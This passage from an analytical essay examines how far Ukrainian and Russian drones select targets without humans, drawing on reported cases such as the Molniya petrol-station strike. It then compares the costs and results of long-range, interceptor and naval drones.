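Software that mapped the terrain and drove the robot would solve much of this, but Lee thought it was underdeveloped. Joshi noted that Israel found ground robots easier to use in Gaza because the territory is so small that visibility and communications are simpler. So a city can be manageable for a robot with a human driver even if it is a bad place for software that chooses targets.

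Ukraine's ambitions have since grown. YAC News' *Fedorov, architect of Ukraine's Army of Drones, launches an Army of Robots* (2026) reports that Mykhailo Fedorov, a former defence minister, wants robots to take a Russian position without infantry within a year, and a humanoid robot in combat within six months. The first target, set in September 2026, suggests that robots were not yet routinely taking ground by themselves.

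### Who chose the target

Several weapons are reputed to select targets without a human. The evidence varies widely, and some of it concerns navigation instead.

Ukrainian military intelligence took apart a V2U, a Russian attack drone, and found an Nvidia Jetson Orin, a small commercial computer suited to AI. According to Defence Blog's *Ukraine finds NVIDIA, Sony parts in Russian AI-powered drone*, the drone probably finds its way by comparing camera images with stored pictures of the terrain, which Ukrainian jamming cannot disrupt. But it carried a modem with a Ukrainian SIM card, so a pilot could also fly it over the mobile network. UAS Vision's *Russia’s New AI Shahed‑136 Drone Uses NVIDIA Jetson Orin AI Processor* quotes a description of the V2U's computer as a system for terminal targeting. These findings show that the drone can navigate and home in on a target, but not whether a person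 or the software chose that target.

The claim about the Hornet is weaker. The Straits Times opinion piece *The killing machines taking over men in Ukraine* (2026) stated that Hornets had "reportedly" struck many targets in Mariupol that June, "all without human intervention", but it gave no source for the lack of human intervention. A month earlier, Lee had described the operator entering the kind of target to look for and the software drawing boxes around possible matches during the flight, sometimes wrongly. Korshak (2026), in *Meet the Drones Attacking Russia*, likewise wrote of Ukraine's mid-range strikes that "it comes down to the pilots".

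Most likely, then, a person set the type of target, the software found candidates, and a person accepted one. Lee's account does not rule out a mode in which the Hornet attacks on its own, but nobody has produced good evidence of one. Even so, the Hornet's software finds targets that no human has yet seen, which is part of what Lee had described in October 2025 as an unfinished goal.

A bolder claim also appeared in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, head of the Ukrainian drone maker Aero Center, told New Scientist about a test of ten quadcopters with a "Terminator mode", in which they would attack anything they found in a given area. The Tom's Hardware article *Ukraine used ten AI-controlled ‘Terminator’ drones to kill Russian soldiers* quotes him as saying, "We just launch it and we know everything will be dead." The test reportedly took place in mid-2024 near Chasiv Yar, a town the two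 armies were fighting over.

If the story is true, software chose which people to attack within an area that humans had chosen. But the story rests on one executive's word. InternetUA (2026), a Ukrainian news site, reports that piloted drones sent to look afterwards found "a couple" of dead Russian soldiers, and people concluded that the quadcopters had killed them. That inference is weak, because there was so much fighting in the area that something else could have killed them. Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) sensibly treats the test as unconfirmed. Even if the quadcopters did kill them, two deaths from ten drones is a rate of about 20%, no better than Joshi's figure for an average pilot, although the drones may have hit things that nobody counted.

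The best evidence comes from a Russian attack on a petrol station in the city of Zaporizhzhia on 6 July 2026, which killed three civilians. Meduza's *NYT* (2026) summarises the New York Times investigation of the attack. Investigators who examined the wreckage of the Molniya drones used in such attacks found cameras and Nvidia computers, but no antennas through which an operator could control them. The computer from the drone that killed the three civilians was unencrypted, so Ukrainian experts could examine its stored terrain images and its code, which they said showed the kinds of target its developers had trained it to recognise. They believe an operator programmed the drone to fly to the petrol station and the software then picked out an object there, such as a propane tank.

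Here a human chose the place and software probably chose the exact target. Ukrainian officials, who have an interest in the story, supplied most of the evidence. The newspaper's reporters did photograph the computers inside two other drones, but its article does not show the wreckage of the fatal one. TechRadar's *Autonomous AI Russian 'Molniya' drone could be using the Nvidia Jetson Orin* describes another recovered Molniya with a camera and a computer but no visible control antenna. The missing antennas are strong evidence that no pilot was flying at the end. They are weaker evidence that software chose the target, since a simple missile can also fly to a programmed point without an antenna. That claim depends on the Ukrainian reading of the code.

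The attack bears on both of Joshi's limits. The drone was flying in a group of about six, but none of them transmitted a radio signal, so they look much more like Horowitz's independent weapons than a swarm. Clutter did cause trouble. According to The Insider, the drone failed to get round a building near the petrol station and exploded before reaching its target. Russia still used the system in a city, although Joshi and Horowitz expected such weapons to reach cities late because mistakes there are so likely and so harmful. That expectation holds only for armies that want to avoid killing civilians, and Russia had reportedly been testing such drones in Zaporizhzhia since May.

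Ukraine's position is not entirely clear. Tsvok has said that the country is not building fully autonomous weapons and that a human keeps the final decision, according to Euromaidan Press. But Meduza reports that Fedorov said Ukrainian forces are testing AI systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Nobody has reported deaths from those tests. The two statements conflict unless a person still approves each target the software selects, or Tsvok was not counting experiments.

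## Long-range, interceptor and naval drones

Some of the longest-range drones automate the fewest decisions. The Shahed, a propeller-driven attack drone that Iran developed and Russia now builds in large numbers, can travel more than 1,000km. Meduza explains that long-range drones follow routes their operators programmed in advance, often flying very low so that radar detects them late. The drones navigate by themselves, but people choose their targets before take-off.

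Joshi has said a lot about what these weapons cost and how armies should combine them with expensive ones, less about how they navigate, and very little about naval drones.

### Long-range strike

A Shahed costs up to $50,000, according to Just Security's *How Ukraine Became a Drone Superpower*. That is about a sixtieth of the $3m that Horowitz gives as the cost of an advanced American cruise missile. The Shahed is less sophisticated, and Meduza notes that cheap drones carry too little explosive to work well against hardened targets. Russia therefore also relies on scarce and expensive ballistic missiles.

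Horowitz argued on ChinaTalk in February 2025 that the Shahed can be useful without matching a cruise missile, because an army can fire Shaheds in large numbers to wear down air defences and give its better missiles an easier path. He calls accurate weapons that are cheap enough to use this way "precise mass". He said armies had paid more and more for each precise weapon for about 40 years, but that the trend had now reversed.

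Joshi agreed that armies were getting more capability per dollar, though he left open whether this was a revolution. He wondered whether the gain would be as large for long-range weapons as for FPVs. FPV makers can buy parts from the consumer-drone industry, but fewer of those parts suit a jet-powered weapon that has to fly much farther and get past air defences.

Russia later launched around 350 jet-powered drones in June 2026 and 1,500 in July, according to *A war of drones* (Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, 2026). So a country can build jet drones in quantity, although these figures do not show how much more each one costs than an ordinary Shahed.

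Joshi told Horowitz that small drones would not replace everything. He expects a "high-low mix", in which an army keeps a few expensive weapons for the hardest tasks and buys many cheap ones for the rest. A cheap drone can't do what a Storm Shadow cruise missile does, but no army can afford as many Storm Shadows as cheap drones. Joshi could not work out what the right mix was, how anyone would know it, or whether it differed between countries. Horowitz thought it probably did, and that it also depended on the war a country expected to fight.

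An attacker can launch 60 Shaheds for the price of one $3m missile, but which is the better choice probably depends on the target and on what follows the drones. If the defender stops 95% of the Shaheds, three get through. Three small warheads could badly damage a fuel depot but might do nothing to a bunker. The defender also has to use up ammunition on the other 57, which helps the attacker much more if better missiles are following.

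The distinction between drones and cruise missiles is also blurring. Just Security puts the most expensive Ukrainian drones at $400,000, well above the price of a Shahed but less than half that of a Storm Shadow. Horowitz mentioned an American request for cruise missiles at $150,000 to $300,000 each.

Governments have found a mix harder to define than to endorse. Joshi said on ChinaTalk in October 2025 that Britain's defence review had set aside about 10% of new spending for innovative projects. Someone involved in the review later regretted the vague wording, because officials could count F-35 fighters and attack submarines as innovative.

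Ukraine's long-range attacks take a lot of human work. The Economist, citing CSIS, reported in March 2025 that the planning document for a strike on a Russian oil refinery with the Lyutyi, a Ukrainian long-range drone, runs to 15 to 20 pages. The drone may need no pilot for most of the flight, but before takeoff the planners have already done much of the thinking a pilot would do.

In Operation Spider's Web, in June 2025, Ukraine smuggled 117 FPVs into Russia and used them to attack airbases deep inside the country. Lee told ChinaTalk that pilots in Ukraine flew them. Smuggling and communications made the enormous distance between pilot and target possible, so the operation is little evidence of autonomy.

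Just Security puts the cost of the drones at about $117,000 and says they damaged or destroyed more than 40 aircraft, worth over $7bn. It gives no source for the damage figures, and its cost estimate excludes smuggling and planning. Even if the true damage was a small fraction of what it reports, it far exceeded the cost of the attack.

Russia has also had pilots control long-range drones in flight. Zagorodnyuk (2026), a former Ukrainian defence minister, argues in *The New Revolution in Military Affairs* that this undermines the common description of these drones as cheap cruise missiles, since a pilot can watch the video and redirect the drone. That is a fair objection to Joshi's cruise-missile remark. But a drone that needs live control is less autonomous than one on a programmed route, and it depends on a link that the enemy may be able to cut. In February 2026 Ukraine managed to restrict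 Russia's use of Starlink on its long-range drones.

Marc Lange, who tests interceptor drones, expects Russia to restore that link with its own satellite network, Rassvet. He also says Russia is fitting jet drones with seekers that can search for targets by themselves. Horowitz had suggested in 2025 that Shaheds might get terminal guidance for the last couple of kilometres. Such a seeker would do more than that, but Lange's account alone does not show how often Russia uses one.

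### Interceptor drones

In September 2025, 19 Russian drones entered Polish airspace. Zagorodnyuk notes that stopping them cost far more than the drones did. Joshi, speaking to ChinaTalk the next month, was more concerned about missile stocks. He said a country can shoot down one or two decoys with air-to-air missiles, but using up its entire stock on them would be "a strategic win for the Russians", because it would need those missiles in a war. He saw cheap interceptors and directed-energy weapons, such as lasers and microwaves, emerging as alternatives.

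The Sting, a Ukrainian interceptor drone, cost about $2,500 in 2026, while a Patriot missile cost more than $3m. As with FPVs, misses raise the cost per kill, which works out at $10,000 for a Sting that hits one time in four. A Shahed costs $50,000, so Stings cost less per kill than their targets as long as more than one in 20 hits, while a Patriot costs more than 60 times as much as a Shahed even if it never misses.

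The Patriot is an extreme comparison because it is most valuable to Ukraine against ballistic missiles. Meduza describes a closer competitor, an American kit called APKWS that turns an unguided rocket into a laser-guided one for less than $30,000. Even if every rocket hit and cost $30,000, the Sting would be cheaper per target hit as long as at least one Sting in 12 hit.

Joshi was right to put missile stocks at the centre of the argument. A Shahed can destroy something worth far more than $50,000, so firing a costly missile at it may be sensible if nothing else can stop it, but a defender can't keep doing this. In 2025, Lockheed Martin made about 600 of the most advanced Patriot missiles, while Russia launched more than 54,000 Shahed-type drones at Ukraine. A full year's production could have stopped about 1% of them.

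He was also right about cheap interceptors, at least against the ordinary Shahed. Just Security reports that Ukrainian firms were making up to 1,000 a day by early 2026, and that in February interceptors accounted for 70% of the Shaheds shot down in the Kyiv region. A crew of two shot down 23 in one night in March. By May, according to Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi, interceptors had destroyed more than 3,500 Russian drones of various types.

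Ukraine's interceptors had been working at scale for only a few months when Russia countered them with jet-powered drones. Altman (2026), in *Russia's Jet-Powered Shahed Drones Are Quickly Evolving*, says the Geran-4, one of the new models, uses speed and altitude to evade cheap interceptors. Harasym, Kelm and Holovinskyi blame Ukraine's political and military leaders for failing to anticipate this. Joshi had reported a similar worry within NATO in October 2025, when officials feared that drones they bought then might be obsolete in 18 months.

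Lange illustrates the difficulty of interception with a Geran-4 flying at 400km/h head-on towards an interceptor flying at 250km/h. They approach each other at 650km/h, or about 180 metres per second. A video delay of a tenth of a second would put the target 18 metres closer than it appears to the pilot, who is trying to hit an area of about half a square metre. The same interceptor could never catch the Geran from behind, because Lange says a chase would require more than 500km/h, which an interceptor drone can hardly sustain for more than a minute or two.

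Software can help steer an interceptor, but it can't make up for a lack of speed. Zoria (2026), in *A hobby computer, a cheap airframe, and a Russian jet drone*, describes an upgraded Ukrainian interceptor, the Zirka, that shot down a jet drone. Its vision software detects the target, tracks it and guides the interceptor to it, while the crew mostly manages the closing speed. This is terminal guidance with some target detection added. Detecting a drone in the sky is probably easier than finding a soldier in a wood because there is much less clutter, so Joshi's point about clutter favours automation here, provided that no friendly aircraft are nearby.

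Meduza writes that interceptors have a short range, so covering the routes drones take across a large country still requires huge numbers of trained crews. Their cameras also have limits, and the Yolka, a Russian interceptor, reportedly works less well when launched towards the sun.

Ukraine stopped a growing share of Russia's jet-powered drones during the autumn. Fenbert (2026), in *Ukraine now shooting down 80% of Russia's jet-powered drones, Drapatyi says*, reports that it stopped about 55% of the 2,730 launched in September. In October about a third still got past, according to Katola (2026), in *Ground robot joins Ukraine's hunt for Russia's jet Shaheds*. Vivdych (2026), in *Ukraine shot down 77% of Russia's jet Shaheds in a week*, reports that Ukraine shot down 77% of jet drones and 91% of other drones during one week in late November. On 6 December Mykhailo Drapatyi, Ukraine's commander-in-chief,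 said the rates were at least 80% for jet drones and 95–100% for ordinary Shaheds.

These percentages overstate the improvement for people on the ground. About 1,230 jet drones got past the defences in September, or roughly 290 a week, compared with 255 in the November week. The share that got through had halved, but Russia was launching so many more that the number fell by only about a tenth. Some of those drones will have missed their targets, and one week may not be typical, but a rising interception rate does not guarantee much less damage.

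The rates also include drones shot down by weapons other than interceptor drones. Drapatyi said F-16s shoot down 40% of the jet-powered drones, and that Ukraine has trouble getting enough air-to-air missiles for the fighters. Some F-16s may be using cheaper laser-guided rockets, which Ukraine has received. Still, this is close to the problem Joshi described, except that Ukraine is using its missiles on armed drones and has little choice.

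Directed-energy weapons have not yet solved the problem of defending against drones, and Meduza wrote in July 2026 that their mass use was still a long way off. Lasers need a large power source, work less well in bad weather, and may not recover fast enough between shots to stop a mass attack. Leonidas, an American microwave weapon, brought down 49 drones at once in a test, but Meduza said no army had yet tried such weapons in combat. Joshi had said only that these systems were emerging, which was fair, but cheap interceptors have so far mattered far more.

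### Naval drones

Joshi's best-known discussion of whether naval drones are new is probably his February 2024 conversation with Dmitri Alperovitch on the podcast Geopolitics Decanted, *The Trinity Revolution in Warfare*. They considered whether uncrewed systems offer a radically new capability or are cheap versions of existing weapons such as torpedoes and cruise missiles. Joshi's later remark about cruise missiles suggests that he leans towards the second view, at least for the engineering, but he was talking about flying drones.

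Ukraine's record at sea partly supports both views. CSIS's *Technological Evolution on the Battlefield* credits uncrewed boats such as the Magura V5 with devastating Russia's Black Sea Fleet. They are small enough to avoid radar, carry 500 to 700 pounds (about 230–320kg) of explosive, and can slip into harbours to sink or damage ships. A boat used this way does much the same job as a torpedo but doesn't need a submarine or warship to launch it.

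In May 2025, however, Magura-7 boats armed with air-to-air missiles shot down two Russian Su-30 fighters over Novorossiysk and Crimea. CSIS calls this the first recorded case of a sea drone shooting down a fighter aircraft. A torpedo could not have done this. The missiles steer themselves towards heat after launch, which is a decades-old form of automation, but putting them on a cheap, uncrewed boat was new. The sceptics have a good case that sea drones are not a new kind of weapon, but Russian pilots now have to worry about small boats that they could once have ignored.

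A surface boat can keep an antenna above the water. Joshi pointed out to Horowitz that communicating with a submersible is much harder, because radio waves barely penetrate water. That affects navigation as well as control, since satellite signals are radio too. The alternative is to send messages by sound, using acoustic modems that Joshi called "very clunky". Sound travels through water at about 1.5km per second, so a message takes ten seconds to reach a submersible 15km away, and the reply takes another ten.

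Joshi asked whether autonomy would work differently underwater or just less well. Horowitz agreed that communication was harder there and said that coordinating a swarm in real time would be even harder, especially as the drones moved farther apart. A submersible may have no usable link for most of its journey, so it has to do far more by itself than an FPV with terminal guidance. In March 2025 CSIS listed extending autonomy to sea and undersea drones among the major remaining challenges. Zagorodnyuk wrote a year later that Ukraine was increasingly showing how effective underwater drones could be, though their effectiveness is not a measure of how much they do without a pilot.
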